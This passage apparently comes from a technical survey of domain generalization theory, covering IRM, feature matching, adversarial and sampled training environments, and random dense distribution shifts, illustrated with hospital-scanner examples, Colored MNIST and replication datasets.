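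In the earlier example, the three hospitals have spurious means (1,1), (2,1) and (3,1). The classifier that uses the invariant feature and the second spurious feature would keep its 92.1% accuracy at a hospital with mean (−5,1), even though the first spurious feature is reversed there. Without the second spurious feature, its accuracy would be 84.1%. At a hospital with mean (2,−1), however, the classifier that uses the second spurious feature is only 50% accurate, and no amount of data from the first three hospitals could have revealed this risk.

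The number of environments needed depends on the rank of the possible shifts. If the shifts span r dimensions, r + 1 affinely independent environments expose all of them. For example, if 500 scanner features can shift in only three independent directions, covering them requires four hospitals instead of 501, provided that the differences between the four aren't nearly linearly dependent.

A shift outside the exposed subspace is harmful only if the unexposed direction helped predict the label in training. If its mean was zero at every training hospital, the classifier gives it no weight, and later changes in it don't matter.

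Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, prove a version of this principle for regression and calculate the unavoidable loss when shifts leave the exposed subspace. In their model,

X = A_e + η and Y = β*ᵀX + ξ.

X might contain a patient's blood measurements and Y the length of their hospital stay. Environment e adds the shift A_e to the measurements. The noise terms η and ξ may be correlated, for example because frailty affects both, in which case ordinary regression gives biased coefficients. One environment has no shift and serves as a reference. The exposed subspace S contains every direction in which the mean or variance of A_e changes across the training environments.

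Kostin and colleagues show that the training data determine the true coefficients β* only along S. If the test shifts also stay within S, the training data still determine the predictor with the lowest worst-case error, and that error levels off as the shifts grow. If the test shifts can leave S by a mean squared amount of up to γ′, the lowest worst-case error that any method can guarantee grows in proportion to γ′.

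Kostin and colleagues assume an upper limit on the length of β*, which implies a limit C on the length of its unknown part. That part could point opposite to the learner's own coefficients in the unseen directions. If those coefficients have length b, the worst case adds γ′(C + b)² to the squared error.

For example, let C = 1, and suppose that ordinary regression gives a coefficient of 0.5 in a single unseen direction and that setting it to zero raises the error in the reference environment by 0.25. If γ′ = 10, keeping the coefficient adds 22.5 to the worst-case error, while dropping it adds 10.25, including the 0.25. If γ′ = 0.1, keeping it adds 0.225 and dropping it adds 0.35, but shrinking it to about 0.36 is best and adds only 0.205. So the best predictor drops the unseen direction when large shifts are possible there, and only shrinks its coefficient when the possible shifts are small.

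Existing methods don't make this adjustment. Anchor regression protects against shifts of a chosen size along directions seen in training, and it is optimal when test shifts stay within those directions. Kostin and colleagues show that when test shifts are entirely in new directions, its worst-case error grows at the same rate as that of ordinary regression.

They tested this on measurements of gene activity in single cells, some of which had one gene switched off. They predicted the activity of each of 28 genes from the three genes most strongly correlated with it. They trained each model on unaltered cells plus cells with one of those three genes switched off. The test cells had either the same gene or a different one switched off, in varying proportions. Anchor regression and a related method did best when the test involved only the gene seen in training. As the share of unseen genes grew,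 both fell further behind a method that allowed for unseen directions. This is encouraging for a theory built on a linear model, but the experimenters knew which gene each intervention had targeted, and a hospital group usually has no list of how its sites differ.

For nonlinear models, exposing the right directions isn't enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues draw a ball around each training mean, large enough to hold nearly all of that environment's data, and construct a predictor that ignores the spurious features inside the balls and behaves like the ordinarily trained predictor outside them. With 500 spurious dimensions and one reasonable choice of radius, it departs from the optimal invariant predictor on at most about one training example in six million, so IRM's usual penalty is almost zero. But on a new environment far enough from all the training means, it matches the ordinarily trained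 predictor on nearly every example, even if the new mean lies in the exposed subspace. To prevent this, the training environments would have to come close to every possible environment, and Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that ordinary training would then be expected to work about as well as IRM.

### When two environments are enough for IRM

In the linear model, the arrangement of the spurious means can help IRM even when the means expose very little. Rosenfeld and colleagues don't state when this happens, but the condition follows from their model if the spurious variance σ² is the same in every environment.

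With equal variances, IRM's constraint allows only those combinations of spurious features whose mean is the same in all the training environments. These are the combinations perpendicular to every difference between the means. Now consider the affine hull of the means, which is the set of all their affine combinations. For two means it is the line through them, and for three it is usually a plane. Let p be the point of the hull closest to the origin. The vector p is perpendicular to the hull, and every training mean equals p plus something within the exposed subspace. The best classifier that satisfies the constraint therefore has log-odds

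(2/σ_c²) μ_cᵀz_c + (2/σ²) pᵀz_s + log(η/(1−η)).

The middle term is the remaining shortcut, and it lowers the training loss whenever p is not zero. IRM's least-risk solution therefore drops the spurious features exactly when p = 0, that is, when the origin lies in the affine hull of the spurious means.

For hospitals at (1,0) and (0,1), the point p on the hull closest to the origin is (0.5,0.5), at distance 0.71, and IRM keeps a shortcut with mean 0.71. For hospitals at (1,1), (2,1) and (3,1), p is (0,1), so the shortcut IRM keeps is the second spurious feature. In the table for the model of correlated hospitals, the surviving shortcut's mean is the typical length of p. A large shared part moves the hull away from the origin.

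Two well-chosen environments can satisfy the condition for any d_s. Suppose the spurious means are v at one hospital and 2v at the other, so the same pattern of scanner features is twice as strong at the second. The line through v and 2v passes through the origin, since 2·v − 1·2v = 0. IRM then gives no weight to any of the 500 spurious features. The pattern v gets no weight because its strength varies, and the other 499 directions get none because they carried no information in training. The classifier is therefore unaffected even if a later hospital shifts in one of those 499 directions.

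This is consistent with the lower bound of Rosenfeld and colleagues, which requires linearly independent means. Random means are almost surely linearly independent when E ≤ d_s, so their affine hull excludes the origin. With d_s + 1 random means, the hull fills the whole space and so contains the origin. In this model, IRM therefore needs 501 hospitals if the environments are random, whereas two designed ones would be enough.

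The design depends on equal variances. If the variance doubled along with the mean, the best weight on the pattern would be the same at both hospitals, and IRM would keep the pattern. Equal variances also always violate the second non-degeneracy condition in the positive half of Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem. Their algebra still leads to the same conclusion, so the condition is stricter than necessary.

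### Colored MNIST as a one-dimensional shift

IRM's best-known experiment, Colored MNIST, also uses two training environments that differ in the strength of one shortcut. Arjovsky and colleagues labelled each image by whether its digit was below 5 and flipped a random 25% of the labels. They then coloured each image red or green to match its final label, with an error rate of 20% in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% at test.

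If we write both the label y and the colour as +1 or −1, the mean colour given the label is y(1 − 2q), where q is the error rate. For y = +1, this mean is 0.6 and 0.8 in the two training environments and −0.8 in the third environment. These points lie on one line, so the shift is one-dimensional and the two training environments are enough to identify its direction. The line also contains the origin, since 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0. The affine-hull condition doesn't apply exactly, because colour isn't Gaussian and its variance changes with q. But the best weight on colour, which is proportional to log((1−q)/q), also differs between the training environments (1.39 and 2.20), so IRM can reject colour.

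The test environment's mean is seven times as far from the nearer training mean as the two training means are from each other. But every combination of digit and colour that appears at test also appears in training, though at a different frequency. The test images therefore don't fall in a distant region where a network could behave differently, unlike those in Rosenfeld and colleagues' nonlinear construction. IRM's test accuracy of 66.9% is close to the 73.0% of a network given only grayscale images.

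Colored MNIST fits Arjovsky and colleagues' remark that two environments are often enough because its shift has rank r = 1, so r + 1 = 2. Zhou and colleagues also note that fewer environments can suffice when the spurious variation has few dimensions or a special structure. They describe Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds as having strong, low-dimensional spurious signals, and contrast them with benchmarks whose shifts are subtle and high-dimensional.

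Arjovsky and colleagues' simulated regression data have ten invariant and ten spurious dimensions. Every noise variance is either fixed or equal to e², where e is the number that defines the environment. Each average in the general-position condition therefore equals a constant plus e² times another constant, so the gradients from any number of environments span at most two dimensions. For a representation of rank ten, the condition requires them to span more than ten, which no choice of noise levels could achieve. IRM's success with three environments must come from the structure of these particular data, which the theorem doesn't describe.

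## Adversarial environments, and environments sampled from one population

A guarantee about new environments depends on how the training and test environments are chosen. In the theorems that need few environments, randomness in the training environments helps the learner, but an adversary chooses the test environment. Chen and colleagues add random noise to every training environment but test on environments whose spurious means have changed sign. Rosenfeld and colleagues do much the same in the simulations for their theorem on IRM. They draw the spurious means of the training environments from a Gaussian distribution, then make further draws and reverse them for the test.

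### Random training environments with a worst-case test

This combination is logically consistent. The randomness matters only while the learner is finding the spurious directions. Once the learner has dropped them all, a test adversary has nothing left to exploit because, under the model, the adversary cannot change the invariant features.

It is less clear why the combination would occur in practice. If the same process produces the training hospitals and the next one, a complete reversal is unlikely, and preparing for it means giving up features that would usually help. If someone hostile controls the next hospital, they may have influenced the training data too.

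One justification is that people can react to a model only after it exists. Spammers can study a filter and reverse whatever it relies on, but they couldn't have designed last year's messages to mislead a filter that didn't exist yet. Another is that a widely used model is used in many environments. Suppose the mean of some shortcut is normally distributed across hospitals, with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1. The shortcut reverses at only 6.7% of hospitals, but the chance that it reverses at one or more of 50 new hospitals is 97%. Most of these reversals would be mild, though, so the worst case exaggerates the danger.

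### An adversary who picks the training environments

An adversary that can choose any training environments can supply the same hospital every time. A thousand copies contain no more information than one, so no number of environments is enough for a guarantee.

The adversary can also hold one spurious feature constant and vary everything else, as with the hospitals at (1,1), (2,1) and (3,1). No matter how many hospitals follow this pattern, any algorithm must either use the constant feature and fail if it reverses, or ignore it and lose accuracy if it is invariant.

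General position rules out such sets of environments by assumption. In the smoothed model, the adversary chooses the environments before random noise is added. Suppose it gives every hospital the same mean μ and matrix Σ̄. The noise still makes the covariances of two hospitals differ by G₁G₁ᵀ − G₂G₂ᵀ, which is invertible with probability one, so feature matching can make progress. But no noise is added to the means, so ISR-Mean, which compares only means, still fails however many hospitals there are.

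The order of moves is essential. An adversary that saw the noise first could choose

Σ̄_e = C − G_eG_eᵀ,

and every hospital would then have covariance C. With 500 spurious dimensions, C would have to be roughly 2,000 times the identity matrix for each Σ̄_e to be a valid covariance matrix. The limit D on the adversary's squared variance would hardly prevent this. It would need to be about four million, and the number of environments in the theorem depends only on its logarithm. A hospital group that recalibrates all its scanners to a common standard has a similar effect without any hostile intent, because it removes the random differences after they arise.

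### Test environments inside and beyond the training range

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, who also wrote the IRM analysis, study adversaries on the test side in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (2021). They replace the single test with a game of T rounds. In each round the learner picks a predictor, the adversary picks an environment, and the learner incurs its expected loss in that environment. The learner can then retrain, as a hospital group could if it collected labelled data at each new hospital. The learner's *regret* is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single predictor in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round shrinks to zero.

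The adversary must build each environment from a fixed set of base environments with distributions p^e:

p^λ = Σ_e λ_e p^e, where Σ_e λ_e = 1.

If all the weights λ_e are at least zero, the result is a mixture, which Rosenfeld and colleagues call interpolation. An equal mixture of two hospitals pools their patients, which differs from a hospital whose scanner lies halfway between theirs. Extrapolation also allows negative weights, down to some limit −a. In Colored MNIST, mixtures of the two training environments cover every rate of agreement between colour and label from 80% to 90%. Reaching the test environment's 10% requires weights of 8 and −7, so a must be at least 7.

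If there is only one round, the adversary gains nothing from interpolation. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the losses on the base environments, so it can't exceed the largest of them.

Over T rounds of interpolation, regret grows in proportion to log T if the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped in the predictor's parameters) and no single predictor is optimal in every base environment. No algorithm can improve on this rate, and ordinary training on all the environments seen so far achieves it. After t environments, one more round adds regret on the order of 1/t. The lower bound depends on how much the best predictor differs between base environments, but not directly on the number of base environments.

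Extrapolation is much harder, because no algorithm can guarantee that regret grows more slowly than T if the adversary can respond to each choice of predictor. The proof uses a predictor with one parameter β and two base environments. With a = 1, their losses are β² and β⁴ + β²/2. Weights of 2 and −1 give the loss 1.5β² − β⁴. The adversary plays this loss when β is between −1 and 1, and β² otherwise. The learner's total loss is then always at least T/2 higher than that of at least one of the fixed choices β = 0 and β = 2.

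This proof depends on a combined loss of −10 at β = 2, which no real environment could have because squared error is never negative. Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that a combination with negative weights may not be a probability distribution, and they leave open how best to define extrapolation. The result is therefore weak evidence about new hospitals.

They also consider an adversary that must fix its whole sequence in advance. Keeping regret below the order of T is then NP-hard, so no fast algorithm can do it for every problem unless P = NP. With unlimited computing power, the best possible regret is on the order of √T, and a version of ordinary training with added noise achieves it. After 10,000 rounds, log T is about 9 and √T is 100, so extrapolation increases the computation needed far more than the data needed.

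These results don't contradict the theorems that favour feature matching, because the game assumes no invariant features and compares the learner with the best fixed predictor. If the adversary reverses correlations so often that the invariant predictor is best in hindsight, ordinary training approaches that predictor's average loss under interpolation. But the learner does so by making mistakes at the hospitals where the correlations are reversed. Rosenfeld and colleagues consider distribution shift "rarely adversarial" in reality, but still recommend the single-round worst case for applications where even a small mistake could be fatal.

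### A selector that works for the learner

An adversary that looks for the learner's weaknesses can be useful during training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study this in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. In one game, a mouse must find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is usually in the top left corner. The mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent can still navigate new mazes but pursues the wrong goal.

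When the cheese is in the corner of a maze, a mouse that seeks the cheese and a mouse that seeks the corner score the same. If few training mazes have the cheese elsewhere, a mouse that always heads for the corner still scores almost perfectly on average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that whenever the share of mazes that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the training procedure's tolerance for error, some policy within that tolerance pursues the wrong goal optimally at deployment.

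Their alternative is to minimize the worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the agent's expected score in a maze and the best possible score in that maze. A selector searches for mazes with high regret, and the agent trains on those. If the agent can see the whole maze, a single policy can be optimal in every maze, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of this minimum is therefore within ε of optimal in every maze, and so under any later distribution of mazes. A selector that searched for low scores instead could pick mazes where the cheese is walled off. Every policy scores zero in such a maze, so its regret is also zero, and a selector searching for high regret would not favor it.

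The experiments used three types of maze game, and the share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.001% to 10%. Agents trained on random levels needed about 10% in two of the games and 1% in the third to reliably learn the right goal. For the selectors, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two existing algorithms. PLR⊥ stores and replays levels with high estimated regret, and ACCEL also edits stored levels to make similar ones. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, every version of both worked at 1%. When ACCEL could calculate the best possible score exactly, it worked in all three games at every share down to 0.001%.

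A practical selector has to estimate that score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the highest score the agent had ever achieved on the level, but this estimate failed in a game where the mouse collects keys to open chests. Distinguishing levels had few chests, so the agent rarely scored well on them by chance, and its estimated regret was too low. ACCEL then did worse than training on random levels.

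Random training depends on how often distinguishing levels occur, but a good selector mainly requires that they can occur at all. When the training distribution contained none, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them. The method also assumes that the reward is correct in these unusual levels. A hospital group could use such a selector with a scanner simulator, but it can't collect data from a kind of hospital that doesn't exist yet.

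### One population of environments

In an older approach, proposed by Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2011), the training and test environments are all independent draws from one population rather than chosen by an adversary. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017) develops this framework, in which both the inputs and their relation to the label can differ between environments. The learner also receives unlabelled data from the test environment, on the hypothesis that the distribution of the inputs carries information about how to label them. For example, a hospital's images might show which scanner it uses, and the classifier could adjust to that scanner.

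The usual guarantee in this framework concerns the average error over the population. *Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022) bounds the error in unseen environments using a measure of the model's complexity. Li, Gouk and Hospedales recommend ordinary training with regularization, tuned by holding out one training environment at a time.

A learner with this aim should often keep spurious features. In the first example of a reversal, the invariant feature has mean 1 and the spurious feature has mean 2. If the spurious mean changes sign at only 10% of hospitals, the classifier that is right 98.7% of the time at normal hospitals and 9.0% at reversed ones averages 89.7%, compared with 84.1% for the invariant feature alone. Cutting the spurious feature's weight to a quarter of its original value raises the average to 91.7%, but accuracy at the reversed hospitals is then only 50%.

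Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, propose a goal between the average and the worst case. For a chosen probability α, they look for the predictor f with the smallest t such that

Pr_e{R^e(f) ≤ t} ≥ α,

where R^e(f) is the loss in an environment e drawn from the population. At α = 0.5 this minimizes the median loss, and at α = 1 it minimizes the worst loss, apart from environments with probability zero. In the example above, α = 0.9 favours the classifier with 98.7% accuracy, because the reversed hospitals fall in the 10% it may ignore. At α = 0.95 they no longer do, and the best linear classifier uses only the invariant feature.

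In practice, Eastwood and colleagues smooth the losses from the training environments into an estimated distribution and minimize its α-quantile. Smoothing lets the estimate extend beyond the largest training loss, but how far it extends depends on an assumption about unseen hospitals. As α approaches 1, the method increasingly penalizes any difference in loss between environments. They prove that this recovers the true causal coefficients in a linear causal model if the causal predictor has the same loss in every environment and a system of quadratic equations, one per environment, has only the trivial solution. The condition on the equations plays much the same role as general position.

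They tested the method on iWildCam, which contains photographs of 182 animal species from 243 training cameras and 48 test cameras. Setting α = 0.9 reduced the average test loss from 1.31 with ordinary training to 0.98, and the 90th percentile from 2.73 to 1.81. The lower average is surprising, since the method isn't designed to lower it. One of their explanations is that the test cameras may not be independent draws from the same population, because the benchmark's test environments tend to be harder.

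*How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (Dong, Gong and colleagues, 2024) weakens the sampling assumption. It requires the test environments to be independent of the training environments but allows correlation within each group. All the environments must still come from the same population, and correlated environments help less than independent ones. Part of the bound depends on how much information the trained model contains about each training environment. If ten training hospitals are copies of one another, the model contains as much information about each as it would if trained on that hospital alone, so this part of the bound is no better than with one hospital.

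### How many sampled environments are enough

Suppose a fixed classifier has unacceptable loss at 5% of the population's hospitals. The chance that a random sample of m hospitals includes none of these is 0.95^m, which is 60% for ten hospitals. A probable guarantee with 95% confidence requires this chance to be below 5%, which takes 59 hospitals. Detecting a problem at 1% of hospitals with the same confidence takes 299. These numbers don't depend on d_s, but they apply only to a classifier fixed before anyone looks at the sample. A learner that uses the same hospitals to choose among many classifiers needs more. Eastwood and colleagues prove that their estimated quantiles become accurate for all predictors at once as the numbers of environments and samples grow, and they note that a tight bound requires many environments.

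In *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024) prove a lower bound on the average error. In their hardest problems there are m possible inputs, and each environment assigns a label to each input at random. The learner must find the label that is more common across the population. Even with unlimited data from one hospital, the learner sees only that hospital's label for each input, which is like seeing one toss of a coin. With E hospitals, the learner sees E tosses per input.

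The excess error of any algorithm, compared with the best possible classifier, is then at least

c · min{ (m − 1)/(Eh), √((m − 1)/E) }

on some problem of this kind. Here c is an unspecified constant, and h is a lower limit on how lopsided the coins are. If the coins are nearly fair, halving the error takes four times as many environments. If they are clearly lopsided, it eventually takes only twice as many.

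The bound is compatible with a logarithmic environment count because these problems have no invariant features to find, and the relation between input and label varies at random. A bound on the hardest problems can't predict failure on a particular dataset. On Colored MNIST, for example, Eastwood and colleagues reached 71.4% accuracy on the reversed test images with only two training environments, when they began with a period of ordinary training. Wang, Wu and Zhang nevertheless suggest that the bound explains why algorithms do poorly on benchmarks with few environments. They count between three and six environments in each dataset of DomainBed, a standard collection of tests, and between 5 and 120,084 in the datasets of WILDS, another collection.

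Wang, Wu and Zhang also trained models on versions of Colored MNIST with more environments. For each environment, they drew the rate at which colour and label disagreed uniformly between 0 and 1. They then tested the models on images whose colours were unrelated to the label. A model that uses only shape can reach at most 75% accuracy.

| Training environments | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
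| 4 | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| 10 | 72.3% | 66.9% |
| 30 | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| 192 | 74.4% | 72.9% |

As in the earlier experiments on separation, ordinary training probably improves because the shortcut weakens in the pooled data. With 192 environments, colour agrees with the label about half the time overall, but only because the population contains as many reversed correlations as normal ones. If colour usually agreed with the label across the population, adding environments would make ordinary training rely more heavily on the shortcut.

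Sampled environments can also help a method learn how the best predictor changes smoothly across a family of related environments. *Continuous Domain Generalization*, a 2025 paper, tests such a method on a simple two-dimensional dataset with 5 to 100 training environments. Test error fell below 10% with 20 environments and below 5% with more than 50.

### Nonlinear mixing and the distance between environments

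When the observed data are a nonlinear mixture of the features, even random environments may not reveal that a predictor relies on spurious features. Theorem 6.1 of Rosenfeld and colleagues concerns the predictor described under low-rank shifts. This predictor ignores the spurious features inside a ball around each training mean and behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor elsewhere. In high dimensions, a new random environment usually lies outside these balls.

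Suppose there are 500 spurious dimensions. In each dimension, patients within a hospital have variance 1, and the hospitals' means vary independently with variance 1. Two random means are then about √(2 × 500) = 31.6 apart. A typical patient is √500 = 22.4 from their own hospital's mean, so balls of radius 27.4 around the training means contain nearly all the training patients. But a patient at a new hospital is typically √1500 = 38.7 from each training mean, well outside every ball. The predictor therefore uses spurious features for almost every patient at the new hospital, although that hospital comes from the same population as the training hospitals.

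The theorem requires the means to be farther apart. With ten training hospitals and balls of this size, they must be about 72 apart to ensure that the predictor matches the ordinary one on roughly 90% of new patients. Much less separation is enough when the features are Gaussian, as the distances above show. In this example, it would take more than 10³⁰ sampled hospitals for a typical new patient to fall inside a ball.

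The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. If the next hospital comes from the same population, the predictor does about as well there as one from ordinary training, which may be quite good when the spurious features usually help. But if an adversary reverses the training correlations, and the spurious signal is strong enough to outweigh the invariant one, the predictor can be wrong for more than 97% of patients.

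## Whether differences between real datasets look random

The theorems that need few environments assume that environments differ from one another in some random way. Statisticians have started to check a related assumption on gene measurements, shop sales, health surveys and psychology experiments. Many of the shifts they studied look random, at least in part, but the shifts of different datasets are often far from independent. Under the model that describes the shifts best, there may also be no feature that stays exactly the same.

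### Many small changes at once

*Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* (Jeong and Rothenhäusler, 2025) distinguishes sparse shifts, which change only one part of a distribution, from dense shifts, which change every part a little. In its example of a dense shift, a second team replicates a study using the first team's protocol, but many small unintended differences affect everything slightly. The paper models a random dense shift in four steps.

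1. Start from a target distribution P⁰ and cut the space of possible data points into m cells of equal probability.
2. For dataset k, draw a positive random weight W_j^k for each cell j, independently across cells.
3. Multiply each cell's probability by its weight, then rescale so that the total is one.
4. Draw the dataset from the resulting distribution.

A data point includes the label, so one cell might hold a certain kind of X-ray from patients with pneumonia and another the same kind from patients without it. A cell's weights in two datasets may be correlated. For example, if one hospital sees unusually many patients of some kind, a neighbouring hospital may too.

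When m is large, a version of the central limit theorem applies. Take any function φ of the data with finite variance, such as a patient's age or the brightness of an image. Its mean in dataset k differs from its mean under P⁰ by an approximately Gaussian amount, and the shifts in datasets k and l have covariance

(Σ_kl/m) · Var(φ), where Σ_kl = Cov(W^k, W^l)/(E[W^k]E[W^l]).

The matrix Σ is the same for every function. If two hospitals' shifts have correlation 0.8 for age, they also have correlation 0.8 for image brightness and for everything else one could measure.

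Suppose there are 10,000 cells and each weight is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The weights have mean 1 and variance 0.25, so the mean of any function typically shifts by √(0.25/10,000) = 0.005 of its standard deviation. Every cell gains or loses half its probability, but the gains and losses nearly cancel in an average over all the cells.

### The quantile plot

To test the model, one computes a standardized difference in means for each of many functions:

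z = (mean in dataset 1 − mean in dataset 2) / (s√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)).

Here s is the function's standard deviation, and n₁ and n₂ are the sample sizes. If the two datasets come from the same distribution, the values of z follow a standard normal distribution. A quantile plot sorts them and plots them against the values one would expect from that distribution, which gives a straight line with slope 1. Under a random dense shift the line is still straight, but its slope is

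√(1 + δ²/(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

where δ is the typical shift in standard deviations. With 1,000 patients in each dataset and δ = 0.05, the slope is 1.5. With 100 patients in each it is 1.06, which would be hard to see. A shift that affects only a few functions bends the plot, because those functions lie far from the line that the others follow.

Jeong and Rothenhäusler applied the test to GTEx, a collection of gene-activity measurements in 44 human tissues from 450 donors. Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*, applied it to three more datasets after transforming the measured quantities to make them uncorrelated.

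| Data | Comparison | Shape of the plot |
|---|---|---|
| Gene activity, using 1,000 random pairs of genes | brain cortex with other tissues | approximately Gaussian |
| Daily sales of 50 items, 2013 to 2017 | one store with nine others | nearly straight, slope above 1 |
| Blood lead levels in US health surveys, 1999 to 2017 | 45 pairs of years | varies from no visible shift to a clear S-curve |
| Medicare payments to hospitals, 2011 | California with other states | partly straight, with bent ends |

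The model fits the stores and tissues well and the other two datasets partly. Zhang and Rothenhäusler suggest that the S-curves come from a mixture of random changes and some other mechanism.

A straight plot shows that the shift between two datasets is spread evenly over the chosen functions, but this is limited evidence of randomness because a fixed cause could also spread its effects evenly. Suppose a software update changes thousands of image features by fixed amounts. If the test functions are mixtures of many features, as they are after Zhang and Rothenhäusler's transformation, their shifts can look Gaussian even though the update does the same thing every time. Two hospitals that install the update at different strengths would both pass the test, even though their shifts would point in the same direction. The smoothed model assumes new noise at each hospital, which a plot for one pair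 of hospitals can't establish.

Better predictions are also weak evidence that the differences are random. Zhang and Rothenhäusler use the model to decide how far to adjust a predictor when only subgroup averages are available from the new population. For surveys at least ten years apart, using averages from 800 people reduced the mean squared error in predicting blood lead from 0.107 to 0.074. But the clearest S-curves also came from surveys many years apart, so the method helped even where the model fit poorly.

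### Replication experiments

Replication projects in psychology are a better test, because dozens of laboratories run the same experiment and try to do it the same way. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) analysed two such projects, which together contain 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. Laboratories volunteered for Many Labs 1, while the organizers of the Pipeline project invited laboratories whose participants they expected to show the original effect.

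For each pair of sites, Jin and colleagues predicted the effect at the second site using all the data from the first but only background variables, such as age, gender and education, from the second. Prediction intervals that ignored differences between sites contained the true result too rarely. Intervals that adjusted for the background variables did too. This adjustment assumes *covariate shift*, meaning that the mix of people changes but people with the same background respond in the same way. The relation between background and outcome must therefore also have changed, which Jin and colleagues call *conditional shift*. They cite earlier work on welfare-to-work experiments in which changes in the mix of people explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

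On a standardized scale, the conditional shift was often smaller than the shift in background variables. The random dense shift model predicts this because it moves all standardized functions by similar amounts, so outcomes should not shift more than background variables do. The experimenters also fix how they assign treatments, which removes one source of conditional shift. Prediction intervals based on this pattern contained the true results as often as they should, and were much shorter than intervals that allowed for the worst possible conditional shift.

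This is good evidence that the differences between these experiments were not adversarial. An adversary would concentrate the changes in the relation between treatment and outcome, where the background variables would not reveal them. But the laboratories were trying to match one another, and Jin and colleagues limit their conclusions to such data. They would not expect the model to hold if one study recruited university students and another only middle-aged people. Hospitals that share a protocol and serve similar patients may resemble the replication sites, but a children's hospital and a veterans' hospital clearly don't.

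### Shifts that are partly systematic

*Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (Jin and Rothenhäusler, 2026) combines the two kinds of change. In its model, a systematic shift first changes the distribution of a few covariates, and a random dense shift then perturbs the result. For example, a hospital may specialize in older patients, which changes the age distribution systematically, while ordinary variation in referrals adds a random shift.

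The test for systematic shifts relies on size. In the simplest case, it flags a covariate if its mean differs between the two sites by more than

z* √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + δ²)

standard deviations, where the threshold z* rises with the number of covariates. With ten covariates z* is 2.81. If each hospital has 1,000 patients and δ² = 0.001, the test flags any covariate whose mean moves by more than 0.15 standard deviations.

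In the applications, the method chooses the systematic covariates separately for every pair of sites, and again for each half of the source data, so it doesn't produce one list for a whole dataset. Its choices are also poor evidence that a covariate shifted systematically, because both versions of the method always select some. One version takes the three covariates with the largest differences whenever none passes the threshold. The other sorts the covariates into two groups and treats the group with the larger differences as systematic. The method also estimates δ from the covariates, so if many of them shift systematically, the estimate rises and the test becomes less sensitive.

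Jin and Rothenhäusler chose three datasets to represent different mixtures of shifts. They consider the shifts in the first, the Pipeline project, to be mainly random. For the second, researchers had deliberately recruited participants from panels that they expected to differ, and both kinds of shift seem to be present. The third contains incomes in US states and serves as a stress test because it may fit neither model. Its prediction intervals contained the true average too rarely for California, New York and Tennessee. Jin and Rothenhäusler suggest that the outcome may shift more than the covariates do, so that a single δ can't describe both.

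The systematic part of this model also differs from a spurious shift in the Gaussian model of hospitals. It changes how common each value of the chosen covariates is, but people with the same covariates still have the same distribution of outcomes. If a scanner's signature is associated with pneumonia at one hospital, the systematic part may make that signature more or less common elsewhere, but only the random part can weaken or reverse the association. In the Gaussian model, the spurious mean μ_e can change the association by any amount. A good fit to the mixed model is therefore not evidence about the large changes in correlation that IRM and feature matching are meant to handle.

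### Tissues, states and years

The same papers contain evidence on whether datasets shift independently. Jeong and Rothenhäusler took 1,000 random pairs of genes in GTEx and, for several pairs of tissues, plotted how strongly the two genes varied together in one tissue against how strongly they did in the other. The relation was clearly linear for one pair of tissues, with an R² of 0.708 (a correlation of about 0.84), while for another pair R² was 0.017 (a correlation of about 0.13).

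The linear pattern seems to come mostly from correlated shifts, not from genes that work together everywhere in the body. Such genes would produce a similar pattern for every pair of tissues, and the R² of 0.017 suggests that their effect is small. The correlation arises partly because many donors contributed several tissues and because neighbouring tissues are biologically similar.

Jeong and Rothenhäusler also approximated the brain cortex by a weighted mixture of four other tissues. The frontal cortex, the most similar of the four, received a weight of 0.78, the cerebellum 0.17, and two kinds of fat tissue a combined 0.05. A statistical test firmly rejected equal weights, which would have been best if the four tissues had shifted independently and by equal amounts.

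Jeong and Rothenhäusler's second application predicts incomes in US states. The training data came first from California and then increasingly from Puerto Rico, whose economy is very different. With ordinary training, adding data from Puerto Rico increased the error for Washington from the start, while the error for Texas first fell and then rose. They instead weighted the two sources so that the shares of about 500 occupations matched those in the target state. This kept the error low for both targets, with Puerto Rico's weight close to zero for Washington.

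The comparison shows that some states are much more informative about a given target than others, which the model allows. It does not test whether the shifts are Gaussian, and other methods that favour similar states might have done as well.

Datasets from different times are a natural example of correlated shifts. In one version of the model, each period's cell weights equal the previous period's weights plus independent noise. Shifts from the starting distribution therefore accumulate, and the shifts after nine and ten periods have a correlation of √(9/10), or about 0.95. But the changes from one period to the next are uncorrelated, so the quantile plot for two dates should stay straight and become steeper as the gap between the dates grows.

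The blood-lead surveys only partly match this prediction. Little shift was detectable between the 2001 and 2005 surveys, but the 1999 and 2017 surveys differed clearly, as expected if changes accumulate. However, the plot for the longer gap was an S-curve, which accumulated random noise wouldn't produce but a steady trend in a few variables, such as falling exposure to lead, might. The 45 comparisons also come from only ten surveys, so they are far from independent.

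### The effective number of datasets

Correlation between datasets limits how much a learner gains by pooling them. Suppose K datasets have shifts of variance 1, and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average shift is

(1 + (K − 1)ρ)/K.

With independent datasets it would be 1/K. The correlated datasets are therefore worth only

K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ)

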